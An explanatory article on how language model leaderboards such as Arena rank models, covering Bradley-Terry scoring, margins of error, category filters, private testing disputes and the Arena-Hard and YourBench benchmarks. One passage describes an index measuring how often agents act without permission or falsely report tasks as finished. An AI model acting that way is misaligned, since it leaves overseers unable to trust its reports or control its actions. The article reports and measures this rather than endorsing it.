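# Personalised and prompt-conditioned leaderboards for language models

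## How a model leaderboard works and what its average hides

A language model leaderboard is a public table that ranks AI models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, from best to worst. The usual kind, a global leaderboard, combines all users' prompts (the text they type in) and their opinions of the answers into one ranking. This ranking is an average, and the model that does best on average can be the wrong choice for a particular programmer or hospital. Researchers and companies have therefore tried to build narrower rankings. A prompt-conditioned leaderboard ranks the models separately for each prompt. A personalised leaderboard ranks them for one user or organisation, using that user's or organisation's prompts, votes or stated standards. Many of these attempts take their votes or statistics from one website, Arena.

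Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, according to Constantin's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). It was first called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, and Messenger Bot's *Chatbot Arena Explained* (2026) dates the present name to 28 January 2026. Its text ranking of 22 November (Arena, 2026) covered 427 models and 9,241,799 votes, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first at 1,527 points and Gemini 4 Argon second at 1,520. Separate rankings cover web development, search, documents, images, video and agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks with many steps. Arena is now a company worth $3.1 billion that sells detailed analyses of its users' feedback. According to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report on its latest funding round, businesses are no longer satisfied with standardised test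 scores and want to know which model suits their own needs.

### From battles to scores

The leaderboard is built from battles. In each battle, a user types any prompt, and the site shows answers from two randomly chosen models side by side, without names. The user votes for one answer, declares a tie, or marks both as bad, and only then learns which models wrote them. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), who set out the method in *Chatbot Arena*, chose pairwise votes because it is hard to get thousands of strangers to apply the same grading scheme, whereas anyone can say which of two answers they prefer. Votes cast after seeing the names do not count, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

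*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) explains that listing each model's share of wins is misleading because it ignores the opponents. A model that wins 60% of its battles against last year's systems may well be weaker than one that wins 50% against the current leaders.

Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model instead, a statistical model from 1952 that gives each AI model one strength number, its coefficient. Writing $\xi_A$ and $\xi_B$ for the coefficients of models A and B, the chance that A beats B is

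$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\xi_A - \xi_B)}}$$

Only the difference between two models' coefficients matters, so adding the same amount to every coefficient doesn't change the predictions. Equal coefficients give each model a 50% chance of winning, a lead of one unit gives the higher-rated model a 73% chance, and a lead of two gives it 88%.

The coefficients can't be observed, so a computer estimates them from the votes by maximum likelihood, which means finding the coefficients that make the votes people actually cast most probable. With two models, if A won 46 of 100 battles, the best-fitting chance of A winning is 46%, and the coefficients follow from the formula. With three or more models, there may be no coefficients that match the results for every pair. Suppose each pair meets equally often, A beats B in 70% of battles, B beats C in 70%, and A beats C in only 60%. No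 three coefficients reproduce those figures, because the first two imply that A beats C about 84% of the time. The best fit is instead the one where each model's predicted total of wins equals its actual total. Here it predicts about 60%, 60% and 70%, so the prediction for each pair is off by about ten points. Chiang and colleagues compute their error margins in a way that still works when the formula isn't literally true, in which case a coefficient is the best one-number summary of a more complicated pattern of wins.

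The site shows new and leading models more frequently, so some pairs meet far more often than others. To correct for this before fitting the scores, Chiang and colleagues weight each vote by the inverse of the chance that its pair came up. The scores then describe a contest in which all pairs meet equally often. Arena says in its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), that this weighting keeps the scores unbiased whatever the sampling rates.

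Singh and colleagues question whether the leaderboard has been fair. They audited about two million battles and found that a few large developers had privately tested many unreleased versions of their models and could choose to publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 before launching Llama 4. Scores depend partly on chance, so picking the highest of several inflates the published score, and no weighting of pairs corrects this. Several of these critics work at Cohere, which enters its own models on the site. Arena's 2026 policy still lets developers test several unreleased versions, but it marks the score of a model first tested that way as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release. Even if the average were accurate, it could still be of little use to a particular person.

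### Points and margins of error

Arena does not publish raw coefficients. It stretches them onto the scale of Elo ratings, the points system of competitive chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Ascent Stats' *Converting Bradley-Terry model parameters to Elo ratings* gives the conversion: multiply the coefficient by 400/ln 10, which is about 174, and add a constant. One unit in the formula above is thus worth about 174 points. Arena describes its own version as multiplying by 400 and adding 1,000, a "purely cosmetic transformation". (The plain 400 is right for coefficients in powers of ten; with powers of $e$, as here, the figure is 174.)

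The point scale makes small leads look larger than they are. A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of battles, while Gemini 4 Carbon's seven-point lead over Gemini 4 Argon in November 2026 means winning about 51%. Even Granite 4.1 8B, a small IBM model at 1,305 points, should beat the leader in more than one battle in five.

Each score also has a 95% confidence interval, which shows how much chance may have affected it. In the first week of September 2026, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of the Arena rankings, Claude Fable 5 led the text ranking with 1,507 ± 5 points on 27,189 votes, and Claude Opus 4.6 followed with 1,505 ± 4 on 72,099. If Arena repeated the exercise many times with new battles from the same stream of users and prompts, about 95 in 100 of the intervals it computed would contain the score that unlimited votes would give. The two models' intervals,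 1,502 to 1,512 and 1,501 to 1,509, overlap too much to tell which model is ahead. Arena accounts for such overlaps by giving each model a range of possible ranks. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own, so Claude Opus 4.6 has a best possible rank of first despite being listed second.

Halving the margin of error on a model's score takes four times as many votes, which makes it hard to rank models on a small slice of the data. For a model that meets equally strong opponents whose scores are already known, the margin is roughly 680 points divided by the square root of the number of votes. That gives about ±22 points at 1,000 votes, the minimum Arena requires before it lists a model, and about ±4 at 27,000.

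The interval around a model's score reflects only sampling error. It assumes the same users sending the same mix of prompts, so it doesn't show how much the score could differ for a user with a different mix.

### The same two models in a different order

Take two models, A and B, and two kinds of prompt. On coding prompts voters prefer A in 70% of battles. On writing prompts they prefer A in only 40%. If a fifth of all prompts are about coding, A's overall win rate is

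$$0.2 \times 70\% + 0.8 \times 40\% = 46\%$$

and A ranks second. Now take a user who spends four fifths of their time on code. For that user the sum is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 40% = 64%, and A ranks first. Neither model has changed, and nor has anyone's opinion of any answer. Only the prompt distribution, meaning how often each kind of prompt occurs, is different.

| Share of coding prompts | A's win rate against B | A's lead in points | Ranked first |
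|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | −70 | B |
| 20% | 46% | −28 | B |
| 33% | 50% | 0 | level |
| 80% | 64% | +100 | A |
| 100% | 70% | +147 | A |

The order flips when coding makes up one third of the battles. More votes would not help the programmer. Ten million battles at 20% coding would measure A's deficit to within a fraction of a point, but the advice to choose B would still be wrong for that person. The 20% share is realistic. In conference slides on the site, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues counted 280,000 coding votes among 1.5 million, or 19%.

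The example has only two categories, so it understates how much a global leaderboard can hide. Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* that requests for SQL, the database query language, make up 0.6% of what Arena users submit. How well a model writes SQL therefore has almost no effect on its overall rank. To address this, they let the coefficients vary with the prompt. Holding the coefficients constant gives the ordinary ranking.

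### Prompts, voters and standards

A global leaderboard averages over the people who vote and what they count as a good answer, as well as the share of coding prompts. Each of these can change while the other two stay the same.

The Chatbot Arena paper directly tested how a model's lead varies with the topic of the prompt. Chiang and colleagues took two models from 2023, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B, and had a third model, called an LLM judge, compare their answers. The judge and its instructions were the same for every topic. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the comparisons on programming games in Python and 53.3% of those on film recommendations. The exact figures are imprecise because each topic had only 30 prompts, and GPT-4 stayed ahead on every topic they reported. But a lead that varies this much between two strong models could easily reverse. The mix of prompts on Arena also changes over time. According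 to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site began in May 2026 to count battles that it had inserted into ordinary one-model chats, where prompts are longer, harder and more often about code. Arena warned that scores might shift slightly.

The effect of who votes is harder to isolate. Chiang and colleagues took 160 battles between GPT-4 Turbo and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and asked two experts, both Berkeley graduate students, to judge the same answers again. The original users had preferred GPT-4 Turbo in 76.3% of the battles, while the experts preferred it in 82.5% and 89.4%. The experts were also told to check facts with a search engine, so the difference can't be attributed only to who was voting. Comparing the two experts with each other is cleaner because they had the same answers and instructions, and they still agreed on only 79.4% of the battles. On the Elo-style scale, one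 expert's votes put GPT-4 Turbo about 270 points ahead and the other's about 370.

Who votes on Arena depends partly on who chooses to take part and partly on Arena's rules. Chiang and colleagues expected mostly hobbyists and researchers keen to try the latest models, and acknowledged that this could bias the results. Until early 2026, members of Arena's community on the chat service Discord could vote on videos that other people had requested. Since March 2026, only the author of a prompt can vote on the result. The same request and pair of videos can now count for a different model because a different person judges them.

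Arena has changed what counts as good work in its ranking of agents, while the users and their tasks stayed the same. The ranking draws on signals from users' working sessions. One of these, steerability, used to measure only whether a model repaired a mistake straight after a user pointed it out. A model that made ten mistakes and repaired nine could outscore one that made a single mistake and failed to repair it, and a model that got everything right earned nothing. On 30 September 2026 Arena changed the score so that getting things right the first time counts. Twelve days later it redefined another signal, on how well agents handle the command line, and reported that "many models have shifted".

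The contrast is starker with the Alignment Index, which Arena launched on 8 October 2026 to measure how often agents act without permission, attribute statements to the wrong source or falsely report a task as finished. IT之家 reported several OpenAI models near the top of the first version, with Claude Opus 5.5 sixth and Claude Fable ninth. Six weeks later, no OpenAI model was in the top fifteen of the text ranking. Some of that gap must come from the tasks rather than the standard used to judge the models, since the index uses agent sessions and the text ranking uses chats.

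In an ordinary battle, nobody tells voters what to reward, so each applies their own standard. One person votes for the shorter answer and another for the more thorough one. Asking voters to judge only a stated criterion, such as brevity, separates the standard from the voter. So does adjusting the ranking after the vote, as Arena does with style control, which removes the estimated effect of length, formatting and similar features.

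Every attempt at a narrower ranking changes at least one of these ingredients. Sorting votes by topic, writing new test questions and predicting a ranking from a single prompt all change the prompts. Rankings by profession change the voters and usually the prompts as well, because accountants and nurses ask about different things. A ranking for one person can change all the ingredients, while a ranking by stated criteria directly changes the standard. Another proposal keeps a single ranking but changes how it represents the voters, on the grounds that one strength number misrepresents a divided population. A 50% win rate can mean that every voter is indifferent between two models, or that half strongly prefer one and half the other.

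## Arena's category leaderboards: filtering votes by topic, difficulty and occupation

The simplest way to tailor a leaderboard is to throw most of the votes away. Arena keeps only the battles whose prompts fall in one class, such as coding or medicine, and fits the Bradley-Terry model again to what remains. The coefficients for a category $c$ are

$$\hat{\xi}^{(c)} = \arg\max_{\xi} \sum_{i \in c} \log P(\text{vote}_i \mid \xi)$$

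This is the same maximum-likelihood calculation used for the overall ranking, except that the sum runs only over votes in $c$, so a vote on a poem doesn't affect the coding ranking. Only differences between coefficients matter, so each category's scale has its own arbitrary zero, and a model that "gains 20 points" in a category gains them relative to some reference model.

By April 2026, Arena had dozens of categories across ten leaderboards. It added seven more for web development in May (*Product Changelog*, 2026) and categories for agent tasks in August.

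### Sorting the prompts

Arena has millions of prompts, too many to sort by hand, so it uses language models to categorise them. *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Chiang and Dunlap, 2024) describes an early example. Meta's Llama 3 70B checked over a million prompts against seven yes-or-no criteria: specificity, domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and real-world application. A prompt counts as hard if it meets at least six, and about 20% did. For example, a request for a lettuce fertiliser recipe with precise amounts met six criteria, while "What is cake" met one.

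These criteria measure difficulty only roughly. A standard textbook integral also met six of them, including real-world application. By late 2025 about a third of all prompts qualified as hard, and Arena wanted something stricter.

LMArena launched Arena Expert in November 2025. The classifier, described in *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories*, is a DeepSeek-V3 model with instructions that the team tuned and checked on a sample of Arena data. It uses only the prompt, not the answers, to assess whether the reasoning and framing look like an expert's. About 5.5% of prompts are labelled expert. Most of these also count as hard under the older test for hard prompts (3.8% of all prompts carry both labels). The rest are typically advanced but non-technical, such as a question about miscommunication in a railway incident.

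The same launch added occupational categories. LMArena adapted the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' classification of jobs to what users ask, merging law with government and dropping the military for lack of prompts. That left 23 fields. Gemini 2.5 Flash assigns each prompt to none, one or several of them. Software and IT services account for about 28% of prompts, writing and language for 25%, and the sciences for 17%. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) independently sorted Arena prompts into 400 clusters and found a similar share for programming, about 30%. Only eight of the 23 fields have a leaderboard, and education, non-software engineering and farming are among those without one.

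The labels describe prompts rather than the people who write them. A help page from Arena (2026) describes the Expert prompts as "created by expert contributors", but the classifier's only input is the text. One of LMArena's examples of an expert prompt asks for an explanation of Kakutani's fixed point theorem and its use in proving that Nash equilibria exist, which either an economist or a student might ask. In the medical category, a patient's vote on a question about a rash counts as much as a doctor's. The data company Scale AI instead groups voters by the job title on their résumé, an approach that Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026) use in *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*. LMArena acknowledges that its labels are probably looser and noisier than human experts' would be.

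### How the rankings differ

The Expert ranking differs substantially from the overall one. Arena's *Studying the Frontier* compared 139 models on general and expert prompts using data from 1 December 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 were nearly equal on general prompts, scoring 1,460 and 1,465, but Opus led by 105 points on expert prompts, with 1,545 to Grok's 1,440. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, these scores give Opus a 65% chance of winning an expert battle and a 49% chance of winning a general one. Models that reason at length before answering tended to score higher on expert prompts than on general ones, with a median change of +15 points, compared with −9 for the others.

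Rankings also differed by occupation. At launch, Claude models dominated software and mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro excelled in writing and the sciences, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 scored highly in medicine.

LMArena also looked for the best generalist by reweighting the votes so that each of the eight largest fields counted equally, which amounts to averaging over a new prompt distribution. It left out the other 15 fields because giving small categories a large weight would have made the scores too noisy. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 1,450 ± 5, ahead of Claude Opus 4.1 with 1,445 ± 7, but the intervals overlap, so it is unclear which is the better generalist.

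There is some outside evidence that the Expert label is meaningful. LMArena compared its Expert ranking with GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark in which human experts judge work on professional tasks. Five models appear in both, which gives ten pairs to compare. The Expert ranking agrees with GDPval on the order of nine pairs, and the generalist ranking agrees on seven. The figure of nine uses the reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.1, but LMArena did not know which version GDPval had tested. Five models are also too few to prove much.

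LMArena also argues that the Expert category separates the best models more clearly. The top 30 span 84 points on expert prompts. Because small samples spread scores out by chance, LMArena drew 20 random samples with the same number of votes from all prompts, and there the top 30 spanned 56 points on average. The figure for hard prompts was 66. The comparison is fair, but the filter is still an inefficient way to tell models apart. Margins of error shrink with the square root of the number of votes, so a spread 1.5 times as wide helps about as much as having 2.25 times as many votes, while the filter discards about 17 of every 18. The better reason to use the Expert ranking is an interest in how models perform on expert prompts.

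### The cost in votes

Keeping 5.5% of the votes makes each margin of error about four times as wide. In the Expert ranking at launch, for example, the reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 led with 1,501 ± 26. Its interval overlapped or touched those of the next eight models, the lowest of which scored 1,456, so it was unclear from the data which of the nine was best.

Narrower categories need far more votes in total. Frick and colleagues estimate that a stable SQL ranking needs 3,000 to 5,000 votes on SQL prompts. Since these are only 0.6% of all prompts, that means collecting 500,000 to 830,000 votes overall, which they round to "around a million" and expect to take months. A ranking for one kind of SQL task, such as joining tables, would need even more.

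That estimate uses a loose standard of stability. Each vote involves two models, so 5,000 votes spread evenly over the 130 models in Frick and colleagues' data would give each model about 77 battles and a margin of roughly ±77 points. Limiting the ranking to 20 models would reduce the margin to about ±30 points. Even Claude Opus 4.6, which has 72,099 votes, would have only about 430 on SQL if SQL's share of votes has held, giving it a margin of ±33 points.

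Broad categories may be too coarse to help anyone choose between leading models. *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (2026) examined five strong models in a public release of Arena votes and found that none consistently beat another within a category. The study had only 3,325 battles for ten pairs of models, about 330 per pair before any split by category, so it could easily have missed modest differences. Still, a category such as "coding" covers both a one-line fix and the design of a database, and two models could appear equal overall if each is better at one of these tasks.

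To collect more votes, Arena turns 10% of ordinary chats into battles, which should help the coding and hard-prompt categories most. Arena found that these battles also introduced new biases. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage when a model from the same company had written the earlier turns of the chat. Arena now estimates both effects and removes them from the scores. In July 2026, Arena (2026) added AutoEval, which gives a new model provisional ratings before enough people have voted. It uses reward models trained on past votes to predict which answer people would prefer.

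Another option is to fit all the votes together instead of filtering them by category. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) does this with about 140,000 votes. It describes each prompt by ten yes-or-no tags and estimates the ranking as a function of the tags, with a confidence interval for each model. This also helps when categories overlap, because under filtering a prompt that is both specific and technical counts towards two rankings, and neither ranking shows which property helped the winner.

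### The best of twenty categories

Dozens of category rankings give a developer dozens of chances to find a flattering one. Suppose a model is equally good in 20 categories and each score has a standard error of 10 points, which takes about 1,200 votes per category. Each score is then the true level plus a random error. The chance that all 20 errors fall below some value is the chance for one error raised to the twentieth power, and the expected size of the largest is

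$$E[\max] = \sigma \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z \cdot k\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{k-1}\,dz$$

where $k$ is the number of categories, $\sigma$ the standard error, $\varphi$ the bell curve and $\Phi$ the chance of falling below $z$. For 20 categories the integral is 1.87. The model's best category therefore beats its true level by about 19 points on average, with no difference in skill behind it.

| Categories searched | Excess at 1,200 votes each | Excess at 300 votes each |
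|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 12 | 23 |
| 8 | 14 | 28 |
| 20 | 19 | 37 |
| 50 | 22 | 45 |

The worst category falls short by the same amount, so a model that is equally good in all 20 categories would appear to have a range of about 37 points. The table would therefore seem to show specialists even if there were none. A model can also come first in a category by chance. If ten models are equally good, each has a one-in-ten chance of topping any given category and an 88% chance of topping at least one of 20.

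These figures assume that errors are independent across categories. But Arena's categories overlap, so a lucky vote on a prompt about medical statistics can raise a model's score in two or three of them. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, the excess across 20 categories would fall from 19 points to 13.

The ordinary confidence interval doesn't account for this selection, since it covers one score chosen in advance. To be 95% confident that all 20 intervals contain the true values, each margin would have to widen from about ±20 points to ±30. Fresh votes are a better check, because if the model still leads in battles held after the developer picks a category, luck in the original votes can't explain the lead.

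Arena's headline result for experts is that Claude Opus 4.5 gained 85 points, the most of 139 models. If none of the models had a real gain, the luckiest would still show about +33, given a typical margin of ±25 on the Expert score. Opus 4.5's gain is far larger, although some of it is probably luck. Grok 4.1's 25-point loss is well within what chance could produce among so many models.

### Private testing and unequal data

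The private testing that Singh and colleagues criticised works in the same way, but with versions of a model instead of categories. They used a simulation to argue that it could add 100 points or more to a model's score. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that this figure depended on a variance the critics had chosen arbitrarily. The company estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive.

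Arena's estimate, which concerns the overall score, is plausible. At 3,000 votes the standard error is a little over six points, and the best of 50 equally good variants would score about 14 points above its true level. But only about 165 of those votes would fall in the Expert category, where the standard error is about 27 points. A developer who chose among 50 variants by Expert score could expect the winner's score to be about 60 points too high.

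Both sides cited an experiment in which two copies of the same model scored 1,069 and 1,054. Arena replied that this difference is well within the margins of error, which are around 20 points or more. That is correct, but because chance alone can produce such a difference, publishing only the higher score gives a model some advantage.

In its reply, Arena said that developers who had tested more than ten variants in parallel would need 2,000 fresh votes to lift the provisional label. Only about 110 of those would be on expert prompts. Arena also said that every developer could test as many variants as capacity allowed and that its rules had been public since March 2024. It had helped Cohere, where several of the critics work, to test nine models in the first months of 2025. Giving every developer the same permission still favours companies with more variants to submit, as Arena acknowledged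 when it wrote that larger labs "naturally submit more models".

The second complaint was about data. Singh and colleagues estimated that 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had together received only 29.7% of the site's data. They also found that training on Arena data could improve a model's results by up to 112% on Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 prompts. Arena answered that an LLM judge, not human voters, scores that test, so the figure isn't direct evidence about the leaderboard. This limits the claim, but the concern remains because Arena's prompts evidently helped a model answer similar prompts in a way the judge preferred.

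Developers do tailor models to the site's voters, as Meta did with Llama 4. Arena said in April 2025 that the Llama 4 entry had been "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena said that Meta should have made this clearer, and it added the publicly released version separately.

### How few votes can change a ranking

A close ranking can depend on a handful of votes. In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) estimated how much removing or reversing each vote would change the Bradley-Terry scores. They then changed the most influential votes and refitted the ranking to confirm the result. In a set of 57,477 Arena votes on 64 models, reversing three votes put a different model in first place.

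| Source of the votes | Number of votes | Reversals that change the leader | Deletions that change the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, text | 57,477 | 3 | 5 |
| Arena, images | 29,849 | 25 | 50 |
| Arena, web development | 10,501 | 12 | 179 |
| MT-Bench, a curated test | 3,355 | 46 | 92 |

How fragile a ranking is depends more on the gap between the top two models than on the number of votes. MT-Bench has the fewest votes but needed the most reversals to change its ranking. A small category with a clear winner can be harder to overturn than a large one with a near tie.

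The result is less alarming than it sounds, because Oyarhoseini and colleagues picked the three votes out of 57,477 deliberately. When they changed 30 votes at random, the ranking barely moved. They also tried a stricter test that required the overtaking model's whole confidence interval to lie above its rival's, which took 13 times as many changes on average. Readers who treat models with overlapping intervals as tied are therefore already protected against much of the problem.

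Removing a whole model changes the rankings more. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues deleted the most influential model from the text data, 28 others changed rank, one of them by ten places. Arena regularly retires models, and a category filter can leave some pairs of models with hardly any battles against each other, so their relative scores depend on a few shared opponents.

Each vote also has more effect on the score in a small category. For a model that wins about half its battles, reversing one result moves its score by roughly 700 points divided by its number of votes. Shifting the score by seven points therefore takes about 270 reversals at 27,000 votes, but only ten at 1,000. Someone who wanted to raise a model's Expert score could write prompts that look expert, because the classifier uses only the prompt. Each of those votes would move the Expert score about 18 times as far as the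 overall one. That person would still have to guess which anonymous answer came from the favoured model and get past Arena's filters for anomalous conversations.

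## Arena-Hard and YourBench: choosing or writing the test prompts

Category leaderboards need a steady supply of visitors who send the right kind of prompt and then vote. With a benchmark, a fixed set of prompts that every model answers, a developer can score a new model without waiting for votes. But someone has to choose the prompts, and that choice sets the prompt distribution just as a category filter does.

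Li, Chiang and colleagues (2025), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-quality Benchmarks*, picked 500 prompts that people had already typed into Arena. *YourBench* (2025) instead uses language models to write new questions from a user's own documents.

### Selecting prompts with BenchBuilder

Li and colleagues call their selection procedure BenchBuilder and the resulting test Arena-Hard. The first version, which Arena described in a 2024 post, started from 200,000 prompts. An embedding model turned each prompt into a list of numbers, so that prompts with similar content had similar numbers. A clustering algorithm then grouped the prompts into more than 4,000 topics. The grouping is rough. For example, in a copy of the test on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, the topic "Cube, Shaking, Box Dynamics" contains both a request for code that draws a cube and a database query that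 happens to include the word "cube".

Next, language models from OpenAI gave each prompt one point for each quality it met, out of the seven that also define Arena's Hard Prompts category. Li and colleagues published scored examples when they launched that category. The table compares the textbook integral, which met six of the seven, with a request for the start of a short story about a man with an iPhone who travels back to 1930s America.

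| Quality | What the prompt must do | Short story | Integral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | Request a particular output | Yes | Yes |
| Domain knowledge | Cover one or more specific fields | No | Yes |
| Complexity | Have several levels of reasoning, parts or variables | No | Yes |
| Problem-solving | Require active problem-solving | No | Yes |
| Creativity | Call for some creativity in the approach | Yes | No |
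| Technical accuracy | Need a technically accurate answer | No | Yes |
| Real-world application | Relate to a real use | Yes | Yes |
| **Score** | | **3** | **6** |

BenchBuilder then averages the scores within each topic and keeps the topics that average at least six. That left 250 of the 4,000 topics, and two random prompts from each made up the 500 prompts in the benchmark.

GPT-4 Turbo judges a model by comparing the model's answer to each prompt with the answer of an older version of GPT-4. The judge first writes its own answer, then picks one of five verdicts ranging from much better to much worse, and a heavy loss counts more than a narrow one. LLM judges can favour an answer because of its position, so the judge repeats every comparison with the order swapped. The 1,000 judgments go into a Bradley-Terry model, which gives the expected win rate against the older GPT-4.

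Testing one model costs about $20, according to Li and colleagues. One of their two measures of the benchmark's quality is separability, the share of model pairs whose 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. In the 2024 post, it was 87.4% for 20 leading models. The later paper reports three times the separation of MT-Bench, an older test with 80 handwritten prompts.

The other measure is agreement with Arena's human votes. It covers only pairs of models whose order is clear in the human ranking. A pair scores +1 if the benchmark puts the two models in the same order by more than the margin of error, −1 if it reverses them by more than that margin, and 0 otherwise. The agreement is the average score over these pairs. This is stricter than an ordinary rank correlation, which ignores margins of error. When Arena took them into account, MT-Bench's figure fell from 91.3% to 22.6%.

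Arena-Hard's agreement is 90.9% with Arena's overall English ranking and 98.6% with its Hard Prompts ranking. The higher figure is less impressive than it looks because both rankings use prompts selected for the same seven qualities. It is still good evidence that the LLM judge can replace human voters on this kind of prompt, since the Hard Prompts ranking comes from human votes and Arena-Hard's comes from GPT-4 Turbo's judgments.

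### Writing prompts with YourBench

Arena-Hard is of little use to a company that wants to know which model best handles its own contracts or manuals. YourBench, a free tool from Hugging Face, builds a test from such documents. It converts them to plain text and splits them into passages, starting a new one where the meaning shifts or the passage gets too long. It also combines some separate passages so that a question can require facts from several places. Several language models then each receive a passage and a summary of the whole document, write questions and answers, and quote the text that supports each answer.

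The tool checks these quotations against the source. For a quotation $c$ and a stretch of source text $s$, the match score is

$$\text{match}(c, s) = \frac{2M}{|c| + |s|}$$

where $M$ is the number of matching characters and $|c|$ and $|s|$ are the two lengths. The tool uses the stretch that matches best. A 100-character quotation that shares 90 characters with a 100-character stretch scores 0.90. YourBench averages the scores of all the quotations behind a question and discards the question unless the average exceeds 0.85. This catches invented quotations, but a genuine quotation can pass even if it doesn't support the answer.

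Different models often write nearly the same question. YourBench groups such questions, keeps one from each group and weights it by the size of the group, so a fact that produced eight similar questions counts eight times. The weights therefore reflect how often the models wrote about a fact, not how often the company's staff need it.

Human annotators checked 2,000 of the questions, with three people rating each, and judged about 85% to be clear, sensible and answerable from the source. Of the models that wrote the questions, OpenAI's o3-mini had the highest share of valid ones, at 96%, but the lowest score for variety, at 0.26 out of 1. Qwen2.5 32B scored 0.93 for variety, with 81% of its questions valid. DeepSeek V3 reached 0.90 on both.

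The main evidence for YourBench comes from an attempt to reproduce parts of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam. The *YourBench* team took seven subjects, including astronomy and virology, and generated new questions on each from a few Wikipedia pages. This took less than five minutes and cost less than $2 per subject. The team then tested eight models on both versions and found that, averaged over the seven subjects, the new questions ranked the models in the same order as the originals.

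The correlation was much weaker, at 0.30, when the team compared all 56 combinations of model and subject. Most of this drop seems to come from changes in how hard the subjects were. The new social science questions were far harder than the originals, with Qwen2.5 72B falling from 91% to 52%, while the new virology questions were easier for seven of the eight models. The order of the models within a subject held up fairly well, with the published scores giving rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.93 in astronomy, social science, virology and world religions.

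Even so, these eight models were easy to rank because they ranged from Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, to Qwen2.5 72B, a much larger one from 2024. The new test was worse at separating models of similar ability. On the original social science questions, Llama 3 70B beat Qwen2.5 7B by 92.0% to 87.6%. On the new ones they scored 50.5% and 50.6%, each with a standard error of 1.7 points, so the new test would not have helped someone choose between them.

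Generated tests can also favour the model that wrote them. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, had models write test material, mainly for translation, and grade the answers. Each model ranked itself first, against the consensus of the others. Part of the advantage came from grading and part from the test material alone, because each model tends to write in its own style and does well on text in that style. More varied source texts reduced the bias but did not remove it. *Silencer* (2025) also traces the bias to several causes and concludes that no single fix is enough.

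YourBench pools questions from several models and recommends several judges, which should dilute any one model's advantage. But a model still has an advantage on the questions it wrote. Generating the questions with models that aren't candidates is safer.

This matters most when the test is used to choose a model. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx, 2025) studied systems that search a set of documents and pass the results to a language model, which writes the answer. Generated questions ranked different search settings in much the same order as human-labelled questions did, but they were not consistently reliable for ranking the models that wrote the answers. This is probably because the generated questions differed from the real task and their style favoured some models. A company that tunes its search successfully with such a test could therefore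 still choose the wrong model with it.

### How a rubric changes the mix of prompts

Technical prompts can meet the threshold of six much more easily than creative ones, even though BenchBuilder's seven qualities may seem neutral. The integral lacks only creativity, so it scores six. The short story could gain two points if the user asked for an intricate plot and accurate details of the 1930s, which would bring it to five. To reach six, it would also have to involve solving a problem or require technical accuracy, which few stories do.

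BenchBuilder applies the threshold to a topic's average score, so an occasional low-scoring prompt can get in. One topic that passed is about preparing for debates, but a topic made up mostly of requests for stories is unlikely to pass.

Sampling changes the mix of prompts again. Arena-Hard takes two prompts from each surviving topic, so a topic with 1,000 prompts counts the same as one with 50. This gives the test variety but discards information about how often people ask about each topic.

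*WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) classified more than 57% of Arena-Hard as coding and debugging. The paper was promoting a rival benchmark, but Arena's own post also describes the set as "mostly well-defined, technical problem-solving queries". LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* put coding at 25.8% of new prompts on the site in 2025 and creative writing at 11.7%. The years and classification methods differ, so the comparison is rough, but coding's share of Arena-Hard appears to be about twice its share of the site's prompts.

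That is enough to reverse a ranking like the one between the programmer's two models, which flipped once coding made up a third of the prompts. A test with 57% coding may well be a better guide than the ordinary average for a programmer, but it is a worse one for a novelist.

Li and colleagues concede that their seven qualities may skew the test towards technical fields. According to the earlier post, the language models doing the scoring could also bias the selection, and the test covers only single prompts, without follow-up. These admissions are fair, but a user can't work out from them how to correct the ranking.

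YourBench also has a rubric, in its instructions to the models that write the questions. The instructions tell each model to act as an expert creator of educational content and to write moderately difficult questions that encourage reflection. Someone looking up the notice period in a contract would not ask that kind of question. Users can add their own instructions about style and difficulty, but they first have to know what their real questions look like.

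### Why agreement with Arena isn't enough

Developers usually defend a benchmark by showing that it agrees with Arena. This is a reasonable check for a cheap substitute for Arena, because it would expose a bad judge or a test that is mostly noise, but it can't show that the test suits a particular user.

Suppose there are 20 models, which makes 190 pairs, and that for one user the better model differs from Arena's choice in 30 of those pairs. A benchmark that reproduced Arena's order exactly would have 100% agreement and would mislead this user 30 times. A benchmark that ranked the models perfectly for the user would match Arena on 160 pairs and contradict it on 30. Its agreement, on the measure that Arena-Hard uses, would be

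$$\frac{160 - 30}{190} = 68\%$$

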